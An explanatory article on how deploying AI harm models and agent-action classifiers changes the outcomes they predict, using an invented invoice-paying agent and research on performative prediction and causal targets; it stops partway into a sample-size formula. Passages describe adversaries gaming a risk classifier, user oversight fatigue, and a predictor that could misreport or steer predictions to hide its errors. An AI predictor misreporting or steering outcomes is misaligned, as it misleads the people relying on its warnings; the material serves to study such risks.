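# Keeping an AI's harm model accurate when its deployment changes the outcomes

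## Harm models and why deployment puts them out of date

A harm model is trained to estimate how likely an action or case is to lead to harm, and how severe the harm would be. Banks use harm models to predict which loans may go unpaid, and hospitals use them to predict which patients may die. Developers of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions) now use them to check an agent's steps before those steps take effect. A value model estimates how much people want an outcome. A common kind is the reward model, which developers train on people's choices between AI answers and then use to guide the AI's training.

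Harm models learn from records of the past. Once an AI acts on a model's estimates, it changes the behaviour and outcomes that those records describe, so an estimate that was right on launch day can become wrong. This can happen even when the model works well, because if its warnings lead people to prevent the harm, the harm rate falls below the prediction.

### From a score to a decision

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, describe a simple formal harm model. Harm is a yes-or-no event H, and the model estimates P(H = 1 | x), where x is the situation together with the action the AI proposes. If the probability is too high, the system declines the action. Because nobody knows which theory of the world is correct, they imagine a committee of wise people, one of whom has the right theory but may be outvoted. The cautious rule is to use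 the highest harm estimate from any sufficiently plausible member. Their simpler guarantee assumes that the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which deployment puts in doubt, but a second result covers data that are not independent draws. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes placing a similar estimator beside another AI as a guardrail that rejects any output whose estimated risk crosses a threshold.

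Treating harm as a yes-or-no event leaves out severity. The scoring rubric in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) combines severity with probability on a coarse scale, grading an agent's actions from 3 (almost no chance of a risky outcome) down to 0 (severe harm likely). A likely mild harm and a possible severe harm both score 1, so higher probability can offset lower severity.

An AI system can also refer a task to a human instead of acting or refusing. The rule in *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) sends a task to a security officer if its risk score passes one threshold or the model's uncertainty passes another. The uncertainty threshold matters because a strange request can get a low risk score merely for being unlike anything the model has processed before.

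Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a widely used system of this type, a classifier that checks the commands of the company's coding agent. The classifier lets safe commands run and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When a command is blocked, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. If the agent cannot make progress after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving commands by hand. To study results, Anthropic also graded harm from 0 (a reversible change to a local file) through 7 (deleting rows from a live database) to 10 (leaking a company's entire source code).

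A value model supplies the other half of the decision, since an agent that refuses everything does no harm and no work either.

### An invented company that pays its bills by agent

Payment agents already exist. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that some keep a final human confirmation step, while others aim for "set and forget" purchasing. The company in the example below and all its figures are invented.

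A company's staff used to pay suppliers' invoices by hand, and 10 of every 10,000 payments were wrongful: made twice, sent to the wrong party, or based on a forged invoice. The company now gives the work to an AI agent. A harm model trained on the staff's records scores each payment before it goes out. Payments with low scores go straight through, those with high scores go to a person, and the agent refuses a few that break fixed rules.

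Among 100,000 of these invented payments, the model puts 10,000 in a high-scoring group, where it expects 50 to be wrongful, and expects another 50 among the remaining 90,000. If each group turns out to contain 50 wrongful payments, the model is well calibrated, meaning that its predicted rates match the actual rates. Discrimination is a separate quality, which is how well the model ranks harmful cases above harmless ones. It is usually measured by the AUC, the chance that a randomly picked wrongful payment scores higher than a randomly picked proper one, counting ties as half. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The invented model, which assigns only two different scores, has an AUC of 0.70.

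The reviewers now start work and stop half of the wrongful payments in the high-scoring group. That leaves 25 there and 50 elsewhere, so the overall rate falls from 10 to 7.5 per 10,000. In the high-scoring group, the model predicted twice as many wrongful payments as occurred. Its AUC also drops to 0.62, because many of the cases it ranked correctly no longer count as harmful. Both measures got worse because reviewers acted on the model's scores, even though it picked the same payments as before.

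Suppose instead that the police had broken up a ring of forgers and wrongful payments had halved in both groups. The predictions would again be too high, but the AUC would stay at 0.70.

### Outside drift and the deployment effect

The invented police raid is an example of outside drift, a change in outcomes that would have happened without the deployment. The reviewers' work is part of the deployment effect, the change caused by using the AI, which researchers call performativity. Fybish and Susnjak (2025) make the same distinction in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, using the terms exogenous and endogenous shifts. Their medical example of an exogenous shift is an ageing population, and their example of an endogenous shift is a triage system that changes which patients turn up.

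Changes unrelated to a model's deployment can make its predictions less accurate. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of several models for predicting kidney injury in hospital, built on American veterans' records from 2003 and tested on records up to 2012. The injury rate fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and all the models increasingly overestimated it, while their AUC stayed around 0.75. Because the researchers tested the models on past records, the models' predictions could not have caused the drift.

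The results for EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, are harder to interpret. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, observed deaths fell from 4.1% to 2.8% while the average prediction rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The AUC moved between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. Care had improved, and surgeons may have begun operating on patients they would once have turned away, which would explain why predicted risk rose as deaths fell. These figures don't show whether the scores also changed what surgeons did. Anyone who acts on the predicted rate can't rely on a good AUC alone, because by the end EuroSCORE ranked patients about as well as ever but overstated their risk nearly threefold.

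Deploying a predictive model can make the outcomes it predicts more likely or less likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) describe a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate. The higher payments make default more likely, so the prediction is self-fulfilling. Traffic forecasts can be self-negating. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, explain that drivers switch to a road with a forecast of light traffic and fill it up. Drivers also avoid a road where a jam is predicted, so the jam may never form.

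Hospital models can make both self-negating and self-fulfilling predictions. Fybish and Susnjak contrast a readmission model, whose warnings prompt follow-up care that keeps patients at home, with a mortality model, whose warnings may lead doctors to withdraw treatment from a patient who then dies. The self-fulfilling kind is more dangerous because it seems to medical staff to have been right, whereas a self-negating prediction leaves a visible gap between forecast and outcome.

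### How deployment changes outcomes

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and sorts feedback by the part of the system that a decision affects: which people come before the model, what they are like, what the system measures about them, what outcome follows, and which cases enter the training data. Someone who runs a harm model also needs to know who or what is reacting, so the routes below don't follow those categories. All the payment examples in them are invented.

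Deployment changes outcomes most directly when the AI itself prevents or causes harm. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how a doctor can step in between the prediction and the outcome and change the state the model predicted. When that works, as Van Calster and colleagues observe, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. If a reviewer at the invented company stops a forged invoice, the records gain a harmless case with all the features of a harmful one. The agent can also do damage that the staff never did. For example, it might accept one altered bank detail and pay a whole month of a supplier's invoices to a thief within a minute.

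Users adapt as well, often by paying less attention. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. In its experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary prompt partway through each session. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the figures in support of a product that replaces such prompts, so the rates may not apply to a finance department, though the decline within a session seems more likely to. Users also loosen their oversight over longer periods. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder's article on an Anthropic study, reports that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions and that people give it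 more freedom as they gain experience. In the payments example, a reviewer who telephoned suppliers in the first week clicks "approve" without calling by the third month. Wrongful payments rise even though the harm model and the invoices are the same.

Adversaries deliberately adapt to a model, and researchers represent this as strategic classification. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) sets it out as an optimisation in which each person picks the features x′ that maximise u(x′, θ) − c(x′, x), the gain from the model's decision minus the effort or expense of changing from the true features x. People make the easiest or least expensive changes first. Visa's *Agentic Commerce* warns of counterfeit shops that set prices far below the market to deceive shopping agents looking for the best deal. The invented company's forgers discover that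 invoices under $2,000 seldom score high, so they split a $9,000 invoice into five.

A harm rate can also change because the mix of cases has changed, even if no type of case has become more dangerous. Pagan and colleagues describe a speech recognition system that works badly for non-native speakers. These speakers stop using it, so the system receives less and less data from them. Suppose that at the company, regular suppliers produce 5 wrongful payments per 10,000 and new foreign suppliers produce 55. If a tenth of payments go to new foreign suppliers, the overall rate is 10 per 10,000. If the agent then makes foreign payments easy and their share doubles to a fifth as a result, the overall rate rises to 15.

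Deployment can change which outcomes get recorded, and this is easy to overlook. Pagan and colleagues give the examples of lenders, who learn about repayment only from people who got a loan, and police, who register crime only in the neighbourhoods they patrol. Van Calster and colleagues note that using a model may improve the measurement of its inputs, and that even this improvement can distort its predictions. The payment agent compares each invoice with every earlier one and finds duplicates that the staff used to miss, so the recorded rate climbs from 10 to 13 per 10,000 although the true rate has not changed.

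Other organisations also change their models in response to a deployment. FICO's *How Fraud Defences Must Evolve to Protect Agentic Commerce* argues that speed has long been a sign of fraud because no human can make hundreds of payments in seconds, but that it stops being one when legitimate agents do so. FICO sells fraud detection, but the argument hardly relies on its authority. The invented company's bank has a fraud model that blocks the agent's bursts of payments. After complaints, the bank relaxes the rule, and a thief who has stolen the company's login can now empty the account in one burst.

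Deployment usually changes outcomes in several ways at once, and these changes can cancel out. If reviewers stop 25 wrongful payments per 100,000 and people who split invoices add 25, the rate stays at 100 per 100,000. A steady rate is therefore weak evidence that the harm model is still accurate.

### Forecasts that come true after publication

Economists worried about this long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that economic forecasting was impossible with economics and statistics alone. A forecast with enough authority would change the activity it described. Twenty years later the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy". The handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) recalls his example of a fictitious bank run, in which a false belief about the bank leads people to act in a way that makes the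 belief true.

In 1954, Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts, and Grunberg and Modigliani, writing about prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed mathematically that a published prediction can still come true after people react to it. Let p be the prediction and R(p) the outcome that follows once people have reacted. The prediction comes true if p = R(p). Such a p always exists if outcomes lie within fixed bounds and R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the prediction never makes the outcome jump. On a square graph with the prediction along the bottom and the outcome up the side, R is an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right, so it must touch the diagonal where prediction and outcome are equal.

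Suppose managers at the invented company staff the review desk according to the forecast, p, and the number of wrongful payments per 10,000 is then R(p) = 10 − 0.25p. A forecast of 10 results in 7.5 wrongful payments per 10,000, and a forecast of 8 results in 8. The slope, −0.25, is the feedback strength b, which is how much the real harm rate changes when the predicted rate rises by one unit. It is negative when predictions prevent harm.

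*On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in a well-behaved economy, unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites critics who think continuous reactions are so unrealistic that the 1954 proof rarely applies. Their objection is relevant to harm models because responses can change abruptly at a threshold. Suppose the invented company hires reviewers only if the forecast reaches 8 wrongful payments per 10,000, and the actual rate is 5 with reviewers and 10 without. Any forecast below 8 then leads to a rate of 10, and any forecast of 8 or more leads to a rate of 5, so no forecast can be correct.

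Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, handles the jump by letting the forecaster randomise. He proves that calibrated randomised predictions always exist for bounded outcomes, without requiring continuity, and that known algorithms can find them efficiently. He also shows that these predictions can be worthless. Suppose the invented company publishes a figure just under 8 in 60% of months and exactly 8 in the rest. The average outcome is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8, which almost exactly matches the forecast. But the forecast hardly moves while the outcome swings between 5 and 10, so the forecast explains essentially none of the variation. A harm model needs to be calibrated, but calibration cannot be the only test.

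### The distribution map

Machine learning took up the problem in 2020, when Perdomo and colleagues first circulated their framework. Standard theory assumes that cases and outcomes come from one fixed distribution, whichever model is in use. They replaced it with a rule. Write θ for the model's parameters (the numbers that training sets), x for the features of a case and y for its outcome. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of pairs (x, y) that follows from deploying the model with parameters θ. In symbols,

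D : Θ → Δ(X × Y),

where Θ is the set of possible parameters and Δ(X × Y) the set of distributions over cases and outcomes. For payments, x might hold the amount and the age of the supplier's account, and y would be 1 for a wrongful payment and 0 otherwise.

Their toy example is a biased coin. The feature x is either +1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θx, and the true probability is ½ + μx + εθx. The last term is the prediction's effect on the coin. Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2. With no model in use, heads come up 70% of the time when x = +1, and a model trained on those flips correctly learns θ = 0.2. Once the model is deployed, it still predicts 70%, but the true probability rises to 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.04, or 74%.

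In the general theory ε stands for sensitivity, a limit on how far the distribution can move for a given change in the model:

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

The left side is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance. If ε = 0, deployment has no effect and the standard theory applies. Given the map, one can look for a stable model, which fits the data its own deployment produces, or an optimal model, which has the lowest loss after accounting for how deployment changes the data. The two generally differ.

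Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list three changes since the 1950s. The predictions now concern individual cases instead of the whole economy, the features can shift as well as the outcomes, and nobody assumes that the model could predict perfectly even if its predictions were kept private.

The distribution map covers only changes that the model causes, so it excludes outside drift. It also treats the same model as always yielding the same distribution, no matter when or how often it is deployed. The map doesn't include how long the changes take, which Kehrenberg and colleagues put at hours for drivers who follow a navigation system and possibly years for loan applicants. They know of no work that has recorded a distribution map by deploying one model after another in the real world and observing the results. Experiments in this research area use synthetic data, or real data with an artificial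 reaction added.

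## Choosing which situation the model should predict

Each version of a model produces its own distribution of cases and outcomes, so the likelihood of harm depends on which AI is in use and what it does with the case. The owner of a harm model can choose among four targets: harm if the AI were not used, harm under the present version, harm under the next version, and harm from each action the AI could take.

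### Four targets and the decisions they serve

One type of payment at the invented company is the first invoice from a new supplier. Of every 10,000 such invoices, 60 lead to a wrongful payment if none are checked, and 20 do if a reviewer checks them all first. Without the AI, staff would check a quarter of them. The present version of the AI sends 90% to a reviewer, and the next version, built to save reviewers' time, would send half. If the checked invoices are no riskier to begin with than the others, the overall rate of wrongful payments in each case is a weighted average of 60 and 20 per 10,000.

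| Target | Invented rate per 10,000 | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if the AI were not used | 50 | Whether to deploy the AI, and which cases need protection |
| Harm under the present version | 24 | Next month's budget for losses |
| Harm under the next version | 40 | Whether to release the update |
| Harm from each action | 60 if paid directly, 20 if reviewed | What to do with this invoice |

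Using one of these rates for the wrong decision can cost the company money. Suppose the company pays an invoice without review whenever the predicted rate is below 30. The present version's rate is 24, so reviews stop, and the rate rises to 60 because it was low only due to the reviews. A manager who compares the update's rate of 40 with the rate of 50 without the AI sees an improvement, although the update would raise wrongful payments from the present 24. A finance department that budgets from the rate without the AI sets aside about twice what it will lose. The department can't budget from the rates for single actions either, unless it also knows how often the AI will take each action.

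"Without the AI" also needs to be defined. It could mean that the company switches off the harm model but keeps the agent, or that it goes back to paying by hand, and the two would probably have different harm rates.

Medical statisticians face the same choice. In *Prediction meets causal inference*, van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) predicted deaths among 2,045 Dutch patients starting dialysis, 749 of whom later received a kidney transplant. For a 50-year-old, the ten-year risk of death was 59–62% if nobody received transplants and 43% if transplants were allocated as they were at the time. The risk of dying before getting a transplant was 34%. Only the first of these figures can inform a decision about whether to transplant.

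QRISK3 predicts the risk of heart attack and stroke over ten years. Its developers ignored statins that people began taking during the study, so some predicted risks are low because similar patients usually get treatment. A doctor who mistakes such a prediction for the risk without statins may not prescribe them to a patient who needs them. Confusion about which risk a model predicts seems common. For five of 16 models that predict death on dialysis, the developers didn't report how they had handled transplants, so nobody can tell which risk those models predict.

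*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems via Causal Domain Shift* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) expresses the targets in the notation of causal inference, where P(H = 1 | x, do(a)) is the probability of harm in situation x when someone sets the action to a. This probability can differ from the harm rate among past cases in which people chose a, because they may have chosen it for the riskier ones. Replacing a with "no AI", the present parameters or the next parameters gives the other three targets. For the invented invoices, the deployment effect is 24 − 50 = −26 per 10,000, and the retraining effect, which is the change from the present version to a retrained one, is +16.

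In their simulation, an alarm triggered preventive action whenever predicted risk exceeded one half, and the share of bad outcomes fell from about 1 in 2 to about 1 in 33. They then trained a new model on data from the period with the alarm, so it learned to predict risk with the alarm in place, which is the wrong target. It gave low risks to the cases the alarm had protected and no longer flagged them. They estimate that deploying it would raise the rate of bad outcomes by 47 percentage points, undoing nearly all the benefit. They prove that the risk without the system is the right target for an alarm if the preventive action reduces risk to a known level. Acting only when the untreated risk exceeds that level gives the least harm with the fewest interventions.

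### Asking as if the answer had no effect

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests asking an AI how probable an event is on the assumption that the AI's answer has no influence, for instance because someone deletes it immediately, which rules out self-fulfilling answers. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the assumption is false as soon as someone reads the answer, so the probability applies to a different situation from the actual one.

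Heitzig prefers to ask what will happen once people have read the answer, but then several answers may be correct. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and investors also read the answer. Announcing a probability of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that probability correct. By picking one, the predictor would determine the startup's chances, though the question gives no basis for the choice. Heitzig would instead have it report a set of probabilities chosen by a fixed rule. Under a mild assumption, this set is the interval from the probability if no answer is given to the self-fulfilling probability that repeated questioning would reach.

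His objection matters for forecasts but much less for alarms. A reviewer deciding whether to check an invoice needs to know what would happen if nobody checked it, and that estimate is still useful after she acts on it. A finance department forecasting next year's losses, however, needs an estimate that stays correct after people react to it.

Comparing an agent's possible actions directly avoids much of this difficulty. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a guardrail that blocks an action if its predicted log-odds of harm exceed those of abstaining by more than a threshold (the odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p)). If abstaining carries a 5 in 10,000 chance of harm and acting carries 50 in 10,000, the odds rise about tenfold and the log-odds by about 2.3. This comparison doesn't count harm that would have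 happened anyway against the action. But the same rise of 2.3 takes a 30% chance of harm to 81%, so an owner who uses this rule probably also needs a limit on the absolute increase in the probability of harm.

### Performative risk, stable models and optimal models

Choosing a target settles which world to predict. It remains to define good prediction when the model itself changes that world. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues start from a loss ℓ(z; θ), the penalty for the model's error on a case z = (x, y). The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

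PR(θ) = E over z ~ D(θ) of ℓ(z; θ).

"Risk" here means prediction error. A model that predicts harm well can have a low performative risk even when a lot of harm occurs.

The parameters θ appear twice in the formula, once in the model's predictions and once in the distribution of the data. An optimal model minimises the loss with both free to move:

θ_PO = arg min over θ of E over z ~ D(θ) of ℓ(z; θ).

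A stable model minimises the loss on the distribution that it has itself produced, with that distribution held fixed:

θ_PS = arg min over θ of E over z ~ D(θ_PS) of ℓ(z; θ).

An owner can test for stability by collecting data under the current model and training again. If no other model fits those data better, the current one is stable. Optimality is harder to certify because data from one deployment do not show what would happen if another model were deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because nothing in the data contradicts them, even when a better model exists.

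The biased coin from the previous section, with its predictions of ½ + θx and its base effect μ = 0.2, shows the difference in numbers. Let φ be the parameter of the deployed model, which may differ from the parameter θ of the model under evaluation. The true probability of heads is then q = ½ + mx, where m = μ + εφ. The expected squared error of a prediction f is q(1 − q) + (q − f)². Because x² = 1, this simplifies to

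¼ − m² + (m − θ)².

Ordinary training uses data from before deployment, when m = μ, so the best fit is θ = μ.

For the stable model, hold φ fixed. The best fit is θ = m = μ + εφ. Retraining returns the same model when θ = φ, which gives θ = μ + εθ, and therefore

θ_PS = μ/(1 − ε).

For the optimal model, set φ = θ before minimising. The error becomes

PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

Its slope, −2μ + 2(1 − 2ε)θ, is zero at

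θ_PO = μ/(1 − 2ε),

which is the minimum as long as ε is below ½.

In this example, ε equals the feedback strength b, so it can be negative, in which case the predictions are self-negating. Sensitivity in the general theory is the absolute value of ε. The table gives the results for a self-fulfilling and a self-negating coin.

| ε | Model | θ | Predicted heads when x = +1 | Actual heads when x = +1 | Performative risk |
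|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Ordinary | 0.200 | 70.0% | 72.0% | 0.2020 |
| 0.1 | Stable | 0.222 | 72.2% | 72.2% | 0.2006 |
| 0.1 | Optimal | 0.250 | 75.0% | 72.5% | 0.2000 |
| −0.3 | Ordinary | 0.200 | 70.0% | 64.0% | 0.2340 |
| −0.3 | Stable | 0.154 | 65.4% | 65.4% | 0.2263 |
| −0.3 | Optimal | 0.125 | 62.5% | 66.3% | 0.2250 |

Only the stable model is calibrated. The optimal model's predictions are systematically off, but their average error is lower. With ε = 0.1, the optimal model exaggerates the coin's bias, which makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. With ε = −0.3, it understates the bias, because a strong warning would push the coin back towards an even chance.

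Suppose heads stands for harm and x = +1 marks the riskier cases. In the self-negating example, harm among these cases is 64% under the ordinary model and 66.3% under the optimal one. Harm among the low-risk cases falls by the same amount, so total harm stays the same if the two groups are equally large. The optimal model scores better on accuracy but leaves the owner less protected in the riskier cases.

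### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two ways to lower performative risk. Suppose a model with parameters φ is in use and the owner considers replacing it with θ. Writing Risk(θ, D) for the average loss of model θ on distribution D, they split the new model's performative risk into

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term measures how well the new model fits the world as it is now, and lowering it is learning. The bracket measures how much easier or harder prediction becomes once the new model has changed the world, and lowering it is steering. In the self-negating coin example, replacing the stable model with the optimal one slightly worsens the fit to existing data, raising the error from 0.2263 to 0.2272. The coin then responds and the error falls to 0.2250, so all of the improvement comes from steering.

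Steering can lead a harm model to withhold useful warnings. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) examines models that take their own prediction into account when estimating the outcome, with a decision rule that picks whichever prediction is more likely to come true. The models scored perfectly on cases they had previously predicted badly, but the paper warns that maximising accuracy can lead to prescribing too much or too little care.

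Scoring a model on accuracy can lead to too little care. Suppose an invoice has a 30% chance of being wrongful if it goes straight through and a 3% chance after review. If the model predicts "harmless", the invoice goes straight through and the prediction is right 70% of the time. If it predicts "harmful", a reviewer steps in and the prediction is right only 3% of the time. The model will therefore choose "harmless", and the company will face ten times the risk it would have faced with a review.

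Asking for a separate prediction for each action helps, but *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) points out that it also lets a predictor influence which action people choose by misreporting some of those predictions. A predictor could, for example, overstate the danger of paying an invoice directly. If the company then always orders a review, it never finds out that the prediction was false. The paper proposes zero-sum competition between predictors as a remedy.

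Bengio, Richardson and colleagues propose removing the incentive during training. Their predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and the consequences of its deployed answers are never used to reward it or choose its replacement. Under their assumptions, training is then unlikely to produce a predictor that hides danger in a coordinated way. The guarantee does not cover mistakes caused by too little data. A strict version of this rule would also make it harder to keep a harm model current, because it would forbid routine retraining on outcomes that the model's own predictions had shaped.

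### Why accurate prediction is always possible and still falls short

Perdomo proves that calibrated randomised predictions always exist by treating prediction as a game. In each round, the forecaster commits to a rule that turns features into a forecast. An opponent who knows the rule then picks the case and its outcome. Existing algorithms keep the forecaster's average errors small against any such opponent. People reacting to a forecast can't cause larger errors than an opponent who is free to choose every outcome, so the same algorithms work when people react to forecasts.

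Perdomo requires the average error to be small under every test in a collection. Each test c(x, p) gives more weight to some combinations of features x and forecasts p, such as new foreign suppliers with forecasts near 1%. The forecasts pass if the average of c(x, p)(y − p), where y is the outcome, is close to zero for every test, a property called multicalibration. One algorithm, K29, finds past cases that resemble the new one and had similar forecasts, then chooses the forecast at which their errors cancel. After n rounds, the final predictor picks one of the n earlier rules at random for each new case.

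After n rounds, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as fast as in ordinary statistics. But each round is a real deployment with a real outcome, and the general guarantee is no tighter when harm is rare. Guaranteeing an error below 1 in 10,000 would require more than 100 million payments. A real harm model may do much better than this worst case, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

For yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, Perdomo also proves that a multicalibrated predictor is stable, provided the tests include the rival models it is compared with. Such a predictor need not be optimal. In his example, the outcome has probability p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. Mixing forecasts of 0.5 with forecasts slightly above 0.5 gives almost perfect calibration. But the outcome's probability is then close to ½, so the average squared error is about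 ¼, the worst that any forecast can produce here.

Forecasting a probability of 0 leads to an outcome rate of 1%, and forecasting 1 leads to a rate of 99%. Both forecasts have an average squared error of 0.01, the best possible. If the outcome is harm, the second forecast leads to 99 times as much harm as the first, but accuracy alone gives the owner no reason to prefer the first.

### Predicting what follows from each action

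An owner can avoid this by predicting outcomes and choosing among them in separate steps. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, contrast two losses. Squared error, (ŷ − y)², measures how accurate the prediction is, while the loss 1 − y, where y = 1 is a good outcome, depends only on the outcome. They propose learning a function p(x, ŷ), the probability of the outcome for a case x under each possible decision ŷ. Anyone can then choose the decision with the lowest expected loss, for whatever loss they care about, without training a new model.

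Suppose a wrongful payment costs the invented company $10,000 and a review costs $20. Paying a new supplier's invoice directly has an expected cost of 60/10,000 × $10,000, or $60. Sending it to a reviewer costs $20 in expected harm plus $20 for the review, or $40, so review is better. If the price of a review rises to $50, direct payment becomes cheaper, even though the harm estimates stay the same.

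Kim and Perdomo prove that a fairly simple model can support good decisions for many losses at once, even when the true function is too complex to learn. They make no assumption about how strongly decisions affect outcomes, but they assume that decisions don't change the features. This excludes strategic behaviour, such as the hypothetical forgers splitting their invoices. Their learning method also needs data from randomly assigned decisions.

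Random assignment makes this kind of causal prediction much easier. Without it, van Geloven and colleagues list three conditions for estimating the risk without treatment:

- Exchangeability: the records contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. If reviewers choose invoices because something looks odd, and nobody writes down what, the checked invoices are riskier than the records show and review appears less effective than it is.
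- Consistency: a case left untreated in the real world has the same outcome as it would have in the imagined world without treatment. This fails if forgers become bolder once they learn that reviews have stopped.
- Positivity: the records contain both treated and untreated cases of every relevant kind. If the company reviewed every new supplier's invoice, it would have no data on direct payment.

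A program that routes invoices using only logged inputs leaves a complete record of what determined each choice. This is an advantage over medicine, where a doctor may react to something about the patient that never enters the file. The advantage is lost if human reviewers can overrule the program without recording why.

The company must also log the prediction made for each case. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe work that adds the old prediction to the inputs when learning how outcomes arise. This can work if the old predictions were suitably randomised or took only a few separate values. It can fail if the prediction was a smooth, fixed function of the features, because similar cases then always received similar predictions, and the company can't use the data to separate the prediction's effect from that of the features.

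Boeken and colleagues prove that features and outcomes recorded under one version are not enough to work out the harm rate under another. Their solution requires that the AI affect the outcome only through an intermediate step, such as the reviewer's decision. Suppose that before seeing the AI's score, reviewers at the invented company record whether they would check each invoice, and they say yes to 25%. The company already knows the rates with and without review, so it can calculate that there would be 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20 = 50 wrongful payments per 10,000 without the AI, and it doesn't have to switch the AI off to find out. The calculation goes wrong if the AI also affects outcomes in another way, for instance by attracting new kinds of fraud.

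In *Precision psychiatry*, Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) argue that a prediction model can be useful without a causal basis, because it can identify people at high risk under current care, and a clinician can offer them extra help that works on average. They think some psychiatrists overstate the case when they argue that such models may be useless or even harmful, but they accept that choosing between treatments requires causal methods. By the same reasoning, a harm model can use the rate of harm under the present version if it only decides where to add a check, but not if it decides whether to remove one.

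Their main reservation about causal models is that nobody can test the assumption of exchangeability on the data, because an unknown cause may always have influenced both the decision and the outcome. The problem gets worse when decisions follow one another, because an early treatment changes the measurements that guide later ones. A finished model is also hard to check, because we see each patient's outcome only under the treatment they received. *Protocol for the development and validation of a risk score*, which describes a lung-cancer treatment score, acknowledges that the usual accuracy checks are not valid for the score's predictions and plans to use newer measures designed for hypothetical treatments.

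*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes randomised trials as the ideal source of training data for such models. A payment company can run a small trial wherever it can afford the possible loss, for instance by choosing at random which low-value invoices to review. The reviewed and unreviewed invoices are alike on average before the review, so comparing their outcomes shows the effect of reviewing. The company can also use those outcomes to test a model that predicted them in advance.

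## Measuring how much of the change the deployment caused

Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 payments were wrongful before the example company deployed its payment agent, and 8 of every 10,000 were wrongful a year later. Comparing the two rates doesn't show how much of the change the agent caused, because forgers may have grown bolder or given up during that year.

To separate them, the company needs to know what its rate would have been in the same year without the deployment. Suppose it left a random share of payments to staff, who paid them by hand as before and never used the model's predictions. Suppose also that 12 of every 10,000 of these payments were wrongful.

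| Comparison | Calculation | Change per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside drift | Holdout group minus the year before: 12 − 10 | +2 |
| Deployment effect | Payments under the AI minus holdout group: 8 − 12 | −4 |
| Raw change | Payments under the AI minus the year before: 8 − 10 | −2 |

The deployment reduced harm by twice as much as the raw fall. If the holdout rate had been 7, the agent would have been making things worse even though the raw fall was the same.

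The result depends on staff handling the holdout payments as they did before the deployment. If the agent made those payments and the company merely ignored the model's scores, any damage the agent did would appear in both groups, and the company would mistake it for drift from outside causes.

Adding a comparison group after the fact may not rule out other causes of a change. One study compared traffic to English Wikipedia with traffic to other language editions after Google introduced AI summaries in the United States. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) point out that some other event could have affected the English articles at the same time. In their own experiment, 1,065 people installed a browser extension that randomly assigned them to different versions of Google search. When Google offered a summary, people who saw it clicked on ordinary results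 0.38 times per search, while people whose extension hid it clicked 0.61 times. When Google offered no summary, the two groups clicked equally often, which makes a fault in the experiment unlikely.

The extension sent a third group to Google's conversational AI search. So many people dropped out or bypassed the extension that Agarwal and Sen treat the group's results as exploratory. Random selection keeps a comparison reliable only if cases stay in the groups they were assigned to. A manager at the invented company who pulled suspicious invoices out of the holdout group would undermine the comparison in the same way.

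### How many cases a comparison needs

The company has to choose its holdout group deliberately. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2023), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, warn against simply using the people who received a risk score but no treatment. At the company, the payments nobody acted on are mostly those the model scored as low risk, so their harm rate would be low with or without the AI.

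Rare harms require large groups. *Actions Have Consequences* gives a formula for the number of cases N needed in each of two equal groups with harm rates α₀ and α₁:

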